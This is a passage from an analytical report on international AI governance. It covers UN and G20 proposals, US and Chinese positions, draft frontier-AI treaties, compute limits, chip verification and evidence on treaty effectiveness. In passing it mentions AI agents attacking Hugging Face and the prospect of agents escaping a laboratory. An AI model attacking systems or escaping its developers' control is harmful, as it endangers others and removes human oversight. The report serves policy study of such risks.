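Singapore came closest to proposing a treaty. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states must "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention". Garekar reports that he also suggested an institution that would do for AI some of what the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) do in their fields. The ITU mainly sets technical standards and, unlike the IAEA, cannot send inspectors to look for hidden activity. Balakrishnan considered it too late to halt AI development, so his convention would govern development rather than pause it.

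The Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a common international legal framework in his speech. That phrase most naturally means a treaty, but it does not specify what the treaty would require. Türkiye may also be more cautious in drafting, as it was over the autonomous weapons report earlier that month.

Guterres made his request on 23 November at an AI safety summit that Barbados hosted with the UN in Bridgetown. He asked governments to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted them to finish the framework within a year and back it with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports.

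Guterres did not call for a treaty, probably deliberately. The next day he told the Security Council that states should urgently negotiate a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but in the same speech he asked only for a "multilateral framework" on AI risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). A Secretary-General cannot open negotiations without the member states. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue his deadline.

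Two leaders in the Bridgetown discussions suggested ways to put pressure on developers without a treaty. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted every government that buys access to a model to be able to cut it off in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale". Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to get access to markets. By then 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Barbados is too small a market to impose such terms alone, but a large group of buyers might succeed, and would not need permission from the American or Chinese government.

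Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a global AI deal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had already presented the country as an honest broker in September (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact has four guardrails (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). People should be able to see when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and is kept from people who would misuse it.

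The government's announcement does not mention a treaty, and G20 leaders normally issue political declarations. The G20 has an advantage over the Call for Control because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so either could weaken or block the text. The Compact's usefulness will depend largely on the technical standards that Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish before the G20 meets in Miami. If these specify tests and reporting deadlines, the Compact could be more useful than earlier declarations even without legal force.

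These proposals add to what scholars call a regime complex, a set of overlapping rules and institutions with no single authority above them. Governments that want progress can try several forums, but others can delay it by arguing in each forum that the subject belongs in another.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the scientific panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

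The incidents of 2026 did not change President Trump's public position. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That month he also told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. But The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that he also brought technology executives together to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation.

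The United States objects mainly to foreign authority over American companies, not to every international text or form of verification. It signed the New Delhi summit declaration, and in 2025 Trump told the UN that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system. The United States might therefore be willing to negotiate an agreement that left enforcement to each government, although Trump's recent statements give little sign of this.

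China's official language is much more favourable to the UN. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China supported discussions within the UN to "establish an international institution to govern AI". This wording is at least as strong as that of the Call for Control, so the request for an institution probably does not explain why China's name is missing. A more likely obstacle is giving independent evaluators access to Chinese models.

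In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, becoming the first major power to formally propose such a body, according to Völkerrechtsblog. The post, by Jianyun Huang, argues for an organisation created by treaty, with authority to set safety standards and monitor compliance. This design is Huang's own and is not evidence of what Beijing would accept. Governments normally need a treaty to found an intergovernmental organisation, but the treaty can provide for members, offices and meetings without giving the organisation power to inspect laboratories.

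China also has strong reasons not to slow down. Balakrishnan said in New York that China views AI in light of having missed an industrial revolution, and has "absolutely no intention of missing it again". Supporting a UN institution commits China to little while the institution has no powers, and it lets China present itself as the more cooperative of the two rivals. Other governments could test the offer by asking whether China would let outside evaluators examine its leading models.

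The United States and China have made modest progress in direct talks. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification, but neither government has much to gain from handing that decision to software. In September 2026, Garekar described efforts to set up a new US–China dialogue as "nascent". A bilateral agreement could cover most developers of the most capable models without waiting for 190 other governments, but those governments would have little say in it.

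The UN Security Council can create binding duties without ratification. In 2004 it required every state to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and it could impose similar duties to contain dangerous AI systems. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council and called for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). But the United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution, so this route is fast only if all three agree.

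### Does agreement have to wait for a disaster?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warned in March that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when governments can no longer ignore the consequences of doing nothing. The history of nuclear safety gives this argument some support, since governments adopted two binding treaties within five months of Chernobyl. In the five months after the attack on Hugging Face, they produced the Call for Control, the Paris Call and plans for further talks, all of them non-binding.

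The difference in harm partly explains this. Chernobyl killed people, whereas most people noticed nothing when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The incidents of 2026 made several governments take the risk more seriously, and Burnham now wants AI control to be the main goal of Britain's G20 year. But they did not sway the American president, whose cooperation matters most for a treaty on frontier models.

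Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that governments already have enough reason to act, because companies have lost control of their products. He wants every country to license AI systems, make developers liable for harm, halt the most dangerous work and exclude companies that do not comply. These are national measures, so a government could start without a global agreement. But a country that hosts no leading developer can control little beyond what companies sell or run on its territory. It could keep a model out of its market and still be attacked by AI agents that escaped from a laboratory abroad.

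Waiting for a crisis is a poor strategy even if Chatham House is right about the politics. The harm might be irreversible. Governments may also disagree about who caused it, whereas the source of the Chernobyl fallout was clear within days. A cyberattack disrupted Britain's welfare department in November 2026. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, but investigators had not established who they were. If a much larger attack looked like the work of a rival state, it could speed up the race instead of bringing the two sides together.

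Although the 1986 treaties were concluded quickly, they drew on earlier work. The IAEA had published non-binding guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on sharing information about cross-border releases in 1985, so negotiators could start from existing texts when the accident made governments willing to accept legal duties. The treaties also required much less of governments than the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took eight years.

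For AI, the closest equivalent would be a duty to warn other countries about a serious incident. The signatories of the Call for Control, Guterres, Burnham and the company heads who briefed the Security Council have all asked for better reporting of some kind. At the next Dialogue in May 2027, governments could agree on a standard form, a list of contacts and a reporting deadline in hours, while leaving open whether to make them binding. A limit on training would be much harder to prepare this way, because governments do not agree on what to measure or where to set the limit.

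## Proposed treaties on the most capable AI models

Researchers have published detailed designs for a treaty on frontier AI. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas) proposes a framework convention followed by protocols. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body certify each country's AI regulator, and that countries without a certificate lose access to trade in AI.

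The strictest proposal comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. The institute warns that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban all large training runs.

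Trager and colleagues and Scher and colleagues both set limits on computing, which they count in operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic.

| | Framework convention | Certification of regulators | Halt to frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Villalobos and Maas | Trager and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
| Main duties | Broad duties on AI in general, with detailed rules where states already agree | License frontier models, their developers and large data centres | Ban large training runs and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence |
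| Thresholds | None | 10<sup>24</sup> operations for a model; 1,000 chips for a data centre | Ban above 10<sup>24</sup> operations; approval above 10<sup>22</sup>; declaration of any group of more than 16 leading chips |
| Institution | Conference of the parties | International AI Organization | Executive Council of the United States and China, with a technical body |
| Verification | By a new or existing institution, from the start | Audits of national regulators, which check companies | Resident inspectors, chip registers, short-notice inspections and intelligence |
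| Sanctions | Loss of market access or AI-related benefits | Import and export bans | Economic sanctions, and military force as a last resort |
| Exit | Left open | Loss of the certificate and of trade | 12 months' notice and surrender of AI chips |

### A framework convention with deadlines

Villalobos and Maas want a hybrid convention that sets detailed rules where states agree and leaves other subjects to later protocols. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this, setting detailed rules for moving waste between countries and leaving a later protocol to cover liability for damage.

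For AI, the detailed part could prohibit highly advanced systems that plan far ahead, may be misaligned or are very easy to misuse. Governments may agree on less than Villalobos and Maas hope. Agents that work towards a goal for hours are now ordinary commercial products, so a ban on planning far ahead would need a narrow definition, and the countries that sell such agents would dispute that definition.

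A single convention could prevent rival ones. Villalobos and Maas think that without it, the United States and its allies might agree on model safety rules loose enough to protect their lead. China might then gather developing countries around a separate treaty that stressed sharing the benefits of AI. A convention that covered both safety and benefit-sharing would give each side a reason to join.

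The main drawback is that protocols usually take years to enter into force. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement entered into force 11 and 22 years after the UN climate convention did, and the two protocols to the biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years. The ozone protocol was the exception, following its convention by only four months. Villalobos and Maas therefore propose listing the necessary protocols in the convention and obliging states to negotiate them, perhaps by fixed dates.

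States can keep a promise to negotiate without ever reaching an agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has obliged its parties since 1970 to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, and the nuclear powers still have their arsenals. A more practical suggestion is to put a basic verification system in the convention itself. The conference of the parties could then strengthen that system without a protocol, which would avoid another round of ratification, although governments would still have to accept some checking at the start.

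### Certifying regulators instead of companies

Trager and colleagues borrow their design from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits whether a country's authorities oversee its airlines properly, and the United States can bar airlines from a country that falls short. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also cites the international bodies in these fields as models, because some of them check whether governments have adopted their rules and whether they enforce them.

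For AI, the process would work like this:

1. A national regulator licenses any model trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The developer must describe the data, training method and hardware in advance.
2. The regulator also licenses the developers themselves and data centres with more than 1,000 chips. A data centre may not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.
3. The International AI Organization audits the country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and then grants or refuses a certificate.
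4. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and may refuse to sell them specialised chips.

The design exposes fewer secrets than direct inspection because foreign inspectors would not have to enter an American or Chinese laboratory. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to check companies for them. The design may not need a treaty, because each country would impose the penalty under its own trade law, much as provincial law makes common grid standards binding in Canada.

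In a stronger version, a country could get a certificate only if its law already imposed the trade bans. Violators would then be punished automatically, whereas states normally have to find the will to punish each one. Trager and colleagues concede that this version could unravel if a key market left. They also cite Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found in 2022 that most treaties had failed to achieve their aims and that those tied to trade and finance did best. This is encouraging, but trade treaties may do better partly because governments often want what they require.

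Trade limits would most affect countries that need foreign markets and chips. They would affect the United States much less, because a group of countries that shut out American AI would lose many of the best models and the chips to build its own. Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. The design covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid it by moving a project into its defence ministry.

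### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium that draws on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues wrote a much fuller treaty text, with 15 articles and a commentary on each.

They would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the threshold at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve any run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> in writing, after checking that the code uses only techniques on an agreed list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the ban's threshold. Companies could keep using these models but could add no more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations of further training.

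The draft measures computing capacity against the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register clusters above this size, and would update the register every 90 days.

Even with limits on chips, researchers could find ways to do more with fewer of them, so the draft restricts research into better AI chips, more efficient training of general-purpose models, and ways to spread training across many small sites. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis could continue.

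The Executive Council would decide by consensus. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the computing limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This would be much faster than amending an ordinary treaty.

The draft's last article would make leaving unusually hard. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, whereas a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can leave on 90 days' notice. The state most determined to leave would be the least likely to comply with these terms. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 despite the consequences.

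### How long a training run takes

A threshold in operations can be turned into a number of chips and a length of time. If a run needs $C$ operations and uses $N$ chips that each perform $r$ useful operations a second, it takes

$$t = \frac{C}{N \times r}$$

An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second in a common number format. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume about 40% of that maximum, or 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would then take about 29 days on 10,000 chips, or about eight years on 100.

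| Chips | 10<sup>22</sup> operations | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |

Training one of the most capable models quickly takes thousands of chips, usually in one place. At 700 watts each, 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts before cooling and occupy a large building. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres of about this size. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

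A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, should be visible if it finishes within about a month. The ban at 10<sup>24</sup> operations is harder to enforce because 1,000 chips could break it in a month and 100 chips in less than a year, which is why the draft covers clusters as small as 17 chips. According to the table, 16 undeclared chips would need five years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume a faster number format and more efficient use of the chips. On either estimate, a secret project of that size would be very slow, at least with 2025 algorithms.

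### Better algorithms erode the limit

Those algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model needs $C_0$ operations today, an equally capable one will need

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{3^t}$$

operations after $t$ years. For a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations now, this gives:

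| Years of progress | Operations needed | Time on 100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 8 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10.6 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 107 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 36 days |

After a little over two years, a developer could train that model without breaking a ban set at 10<sup>24</sup> operations. After about 4.2 years, a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, small enough to need no approval, would produce a model as capable as one that the ban forbids today. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

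Both computing-based designs allow an institution to lower the threshold each year, but it would then have to inspect ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues consider such inspections undesirable even if feasible, which is their main reason for restricting research. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training. Jakub Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity has a similar problem, because a developer can measure perplexity only once training is under way.

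A cap on training also does not limit the abilities a model gains by using more computing power on each answer. It still allows people to use existing models, so it would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Scher and colleagues warned that if a model could do much of the work of AI research, a treaty would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously pose this problem. A year later, OpenAI was describing AI-accelerated research, so a treaty drafted now would probably need the more intrusive controls on use.

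### How inspectors could check

Verification would start in chip factories. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines used to produce them. Inspectors could count new chips at a few sites and follow each one to a data centre. China's growing chip industry would add sites, and Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty led by Beijing. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

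Finding the chips already sold is harder. Governments could require owners to report them, then compare the reports with sales records, electricity use and satellite images.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they also need to know how the chips are being used. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors connect the chips with slow network cables, the chips can still run finished models but are of little use for large training runs. An operator could also declare what its chips had computed, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the work to check that the results match.

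| Method | What it could establish | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Companies keep records and the United States controls exports, but there is no international register |
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are | Already feasible for the biggest sites |
| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are there | No treaty provides for it; the European Commission can demand access to the computers that run models covered by EU law |
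| Slow cables, with power and heat readings | Whether chips are training a model or running one | The basic equipment exists, but not an inspectorate to use it |
| Repeating declared work | Whether an operator's account is true | Proposed, not in routine use |
| Controls built into chips | Where chips are and how people use them, checked remotely | In development |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) stresses that a national regulator and a treaty inspectorate have different requirements for hardware-level tools. A regulator can usually rely on its own country's police and courts, but a treaty inspectorate must allow for the government helping to hide the chips, so its equipment must withstand tampering by a state.

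Controls built into chips do not yet meet that standard. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing them would take two to five years, and say they knew of no significant progress by late 2025. In August 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers still working on the technology. Until it is ready, a treaty would need people inside data centres.

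Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that frontier development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That is credible for a large, declared data centre, but it is much harder to show that no undeclared one exists. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws warnings for AI from arms control, beginning with the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. An AI treaty might likewise leave out smaller data centres, a gap that better algorithms would make more dangerous every year.

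### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Many proposals call for an "IAEA for AI". The IAEA's inspectors count nuclear material, and the agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. That figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. On the estimate above, the equivalent figure for AI would fall by two thirds a year. A trained model is even harder to account for, because anyone with access to the file can copy it.

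Chips are the best counterpart to uranium because they are physical, expensive and made in a few factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal by Haydn Belfield for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the uranium in an ordinary power reactor needs difficult further processing before it can be used in a bomb, whereas chips that run a chatbot may be able to train a new model the same day. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor how chips are used as well as count them.

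The comparison between an AI inspectorate and the IAEA is weakest on who holds the dangerous items. The IAEA mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not acquire them, and the established nuclear powers do not have to open their weapons programmes. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, which lead in AI. Trager and colleagues point out that the nuclear powers share an interest in stopping others from getting the bomb, whereas the interests of the leading AI powers diverge more. Trager and colleagues also fear that states would use inspections to learn rivals' secrets, as some are thought to have done through the IAEA.

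The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent for an AI treaty, because each rival inspected the other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of designated factories for 13 years and X-ray some of the vehicles that left. The 1991 START treaty led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. These treaties show that rivals can accept intrusive checks without trusting each other. They can also collapse, as the missile treaty did after the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations.

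The IAEA offers tested monitoring methods. It uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at more than 700 facilities, and similar equipment could guard a data centre. But its compulsory inspections do not cover safety. An AI agency designed the same way could confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without establishing that the resulting model was safe.

### Would it come too late, and would anyone join?

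Even supporters of a treaty accept that negotiation may be slow. Trager and colleagues propose that a summit set a six-month deadline for agreeing on the new organisation's structure. Standards would come later, and the organisation might start with a small group of countries. Scher and colleagues propose building up to a halt in stages. Governments could begin now, without a treaty, by tracking chips, funding verification trials and setting up an AI hotline between Washington and Beijing. Each of these steps would make compliance with a later treaty easier to check.

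Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that warnings from AI industry leaders make international legal work urgent. Koh, who was the US State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama, knows how slow treaties are. Urgency is a good reason to start drafting, but it does not determine which design to draft. If anything, it favours designs that can begin with existing national laws.

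Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, reply to pessimists that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü ran the organisation that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. That convention is good evidence for their view, because by July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. However, investigators found that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Most armies also had little use for chemical weapons by the time they gave them up, whereas governments and companies expect enormous gains from AI. The precedent is therefore stronger evidence that inspections are feasible than that states would be willing to stop.

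Without the United States and China, a halt would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that the next competitor would need a couple of years if both countries did. They expect the two governments to bring in nearly everyone else through their influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. But they admit that the political will does not exist, and neither government has since asked for a halt.

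*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. This may be true if each can see what the other is doing, but as in a stag hunt, mistrust alone could keep the AI race going. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) accepts the lack of trust and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The missile treaties suggest this is possible, as long as both sides agree beforehand on what counts as a warning and who can apply the brakes.

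### Power, lost benefits and cheating

The halt would concentrate power in the United States and China, which could amend the agreement for every party while other governments could only make recommendations. Inspectors would also interview AI researchers and track where some of them worked. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because superintelligence built by a private company might leave between one and ten people in control of it. That argument supports some kind of public control, but it doesn't justify a council of only two countries. Trager and colleagues would give the leading AI countries guaranteed influence on a board that also included other states and outside experts.

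The provision on force raises a more serious legal problem. Scher and colleagues would let any party sabotage or bomb a data centre as a last resort, even in a country that never joined, and they describe this as self-defence under the UN Charter. The Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most governments do not accept that this covers a danger that has not yet materialised. A treaty cannot override the Charter or take away the rights of countries that have not joined it. Such a strike would probably be illegal without the Security Council's approval. Against a nuclear-armed state, it could also start the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent.

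Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would deprive people of useful AI, end the United States' lead and hurt industry and financial markets. To limit the damage, people could keep using existing models, and the technical body could exempt fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. Whether a halt is worth the remaining losses depends mostly on how likely disaster is. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt lasting decades. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand, and expects AI to cure diseases, could reasonably refuse. The other two designs would do less of this damage because they let development continue, but they rely on regulators recognising a dangerous model in time.

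Cheating is the hardest objection for the proposed halt to answer, and its rules for inspecting suspected sites are weak. The short-notice inspections are modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which go ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop them. Scher and colleagues instead require consensus in their own Executive Council, so China could veto an inspection of a suspected Chinese site, and the United States could veto one on its own territory. Resident inspectors would still monitor declared data centres, but a country that cheated would use an undeclared one. The chemical weapons rule would not work in a council of two, so the agreement would need to give each side a fixed number of inspections that the other could not refuse.

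To detect secret AI projects, each country would also use its own spies and satellites, and the parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that a large secret project would be hard to hide. Hiding one will become easier as AI systems take over more of the research, because the project will need fewer people who might report it.

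## What the cases show about soft and binding rules

The ten cases differ in legal form, who has to follow the rules, who checks compliance, and the consequences of a breach. The times in the table run from the event or draft that started each effort, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Case | Legal form | Precision | Who joined | Who checks | Penalty | Time to agree | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
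| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Treaty | Low to moderate | 98 parties | Other parties, by peer review | None | 8 years after Chernobyl | Some stronger regulators, but not Japan's before 2011 |
| North American grid standards | National and provincial law | High | Power companies in the United States and much of Canada | Auditors from NERC and regional bodies | Fines | 4 years after the 2003 blackout | No blackout as large since, cause uncertain |
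| UN cyber norms | Soft law | Low | All UN members | Nobody | None | 1 year for the 2015 expert group | Attacks on grids continued |
| Company pledges at Seoul | Soft law | Mixed | 20 companies | Nobody officially | None | Months | Many published frameworks; leading developers weakened promises to pause |
| Government AI principles and summits | Soft law | Low | From 9 to 193 governments | OECD and UNESCO collect reports | None | Months to 2 years | Shared definitions, little evidence of safer conduct |
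| Council of Europe AI convention | Treaty, not yet in force | Low | 21 signatories, 1 ratification | Conference of the parties, once in force | None | 2 years to adopt | None yet |
| EU AI Act | Binding regulation | Moderate, higher with its code | 27 member states | European Commission and national authorities | Fines, loss of market access | 3 years from draft to law | New company frameworks; no fine on a model developer yet |
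| Autonomous weapons talks | Principles, possibly a protocol later | Low | 128 parties to the CCW | Nobody | None | 12 years without a binding rule | Agreed text, no new limits |
| UN calls for an AI agreement | Soft law | Low | 20 countries behind the Call for Control | Nobody | None | 2 months after the Hugging Face break-in | Further talks, but no treaty negotiations |
| Proposed frontier AI treaties | Treaty, if adopted | High in the designs that limit computing | Nobody | International inspectors or auditors | Trade bans, sanctions or force | Not started | None |

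Only the grid standards and the EU AI Act have penalties that someone can impose today, and those penalties fall on companies. Where governments made promises to each other about their own conduct, nobody can punish them under the agreement itself for breaking those promises, even if it is a treaty. Governments still do more under the Convention on Nuclear Safety than under the cyber norms, mainly because the convention requires them to report on a timetable and answer written questions.

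Soft law was usually quicker, but how much governments had to commit to explains the speed at least as well as legal form does. The two nuclear treaties of 1986 took five months because they required little of governments. Most countries represented in A Coruña did not support even a voluntary declaration on military AI.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes a trade-off between breadth and depth, in which stricter rules usually attract fewer members. Its example is the Paris Agreement on climate change. Negotiators kept the agreement's legal obligations few so that the American president could join without Senate approval. This weakened the agreement for every party, and the United States has since left it twice.

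The results are the hardest part of the table to compare because engineers can count blackouts, while the effect of a company pledge appears mostly in documents. Half of the cases are also less than four years old, so more evidence is needed.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. Over ten years they searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of a treaty between more than two countries, and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. More than 250,000 treaties exist, so researchers have tested only a tiny fraction of them.

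*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but it found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour, possibly because repressive governments signed it for diplomatic credit and then faced few consequences. By contrast, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was associated with lower rates of child labour.

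The team compared treaties in fields other than trade and finance, with and without four features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. Taken literally, that conclusion would count against the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the Council of Europe's AI convention.

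Treaties from smaller negotiating forums also tended to do better, perhaps because large groups working by consensus water down the text. Democracy Without Borders reports that the effects were largest around signature, much smaller at ratification and absent at entry into force. Hoffman takes this to suggest that treaties work more through negotiation and social pressure than through law. If so, the Council of Europe's AI convention may already have had most of its effect, though there is little sign of any effect so far.

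Governments choose which treaties to join, which complicates all of this research because those that join may differ from the rest in ways that have nothing to do with the treaty. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Jana von Stein (2005) re-examined an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule under which countries promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons had found that countries that accepted the rule mostly kept it. Von Stein corrected for the conditions that led them to accept it and found that the commitment itself had little effect.

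Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both screen out unwilling states and constrain the others. They also disputed von Stein's statistics. The disagreement is still a good reason to treat the 2022 review with caution, because selection can bias results in either direction. A treaty looks effective if it attracts countries that would have complied anyway, and ineffective if it attracts those with the worst problems. Selection may also explain part of the finding on enforcement, since a government accepts sanctions more readily when it expects to comply.

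There is a technical problem too. To compare studies of very different outcomes, the team converted their results to Z-statistics:

$$Z = \frac{\text{estimated effect}}{\text{standard error}}$$

The standard error measures the uncertainty of the estimate. An effect of 1 with a standard error of 0.2 gives a Z of 5, while an effect of 10 with a standard error of 5 gives a Z of only 2. The pooled figures are therefore better evidence of how reliably researchers detected an effect than of how big it was.

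The result on oversight and transparency may not apply to treaties with sanctions. Under the compliance formula, better monitoring of a treaty without sanctions can help only through the loss of reputation. Oversight could therefore seem useless across many such treaties and still be essential to a treaty that has sanctions.

*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team's published protocol, set out the comparisons between policy fields and enforcement mechanisms in advance. This protected against one common fault, searching the data for interesting patterns afterwards. But no method of this kind can measure how many reactor accidents the nuclear treaties prevented, because there have been too few accidents.

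The review also did not test soft law, so the failures of treaties are not evidence that declarations would have done better. One discouraging evaluation of soft law concerns a 2010 World Health Organization code that asks rich countries not to recruit health workers from countries that are short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews in four high-income countries, conducted 11 months and four years after the code's adoption. Both times, most interviewees said the code had led to no significant change in policy.

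Trade treaties probably succeed in large part because of how trade works. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that trade partners exchange concessions, so each has a direct interest in the other's compliance. A government has no comparable interest in whether another respects human rights, and human rights treaties rely on reports and complaints. A limit on frontier AI would be most like disarmament, where independent inspection is important because a single violator can endanger everyone.

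### How much AI soft law has any enforcement?

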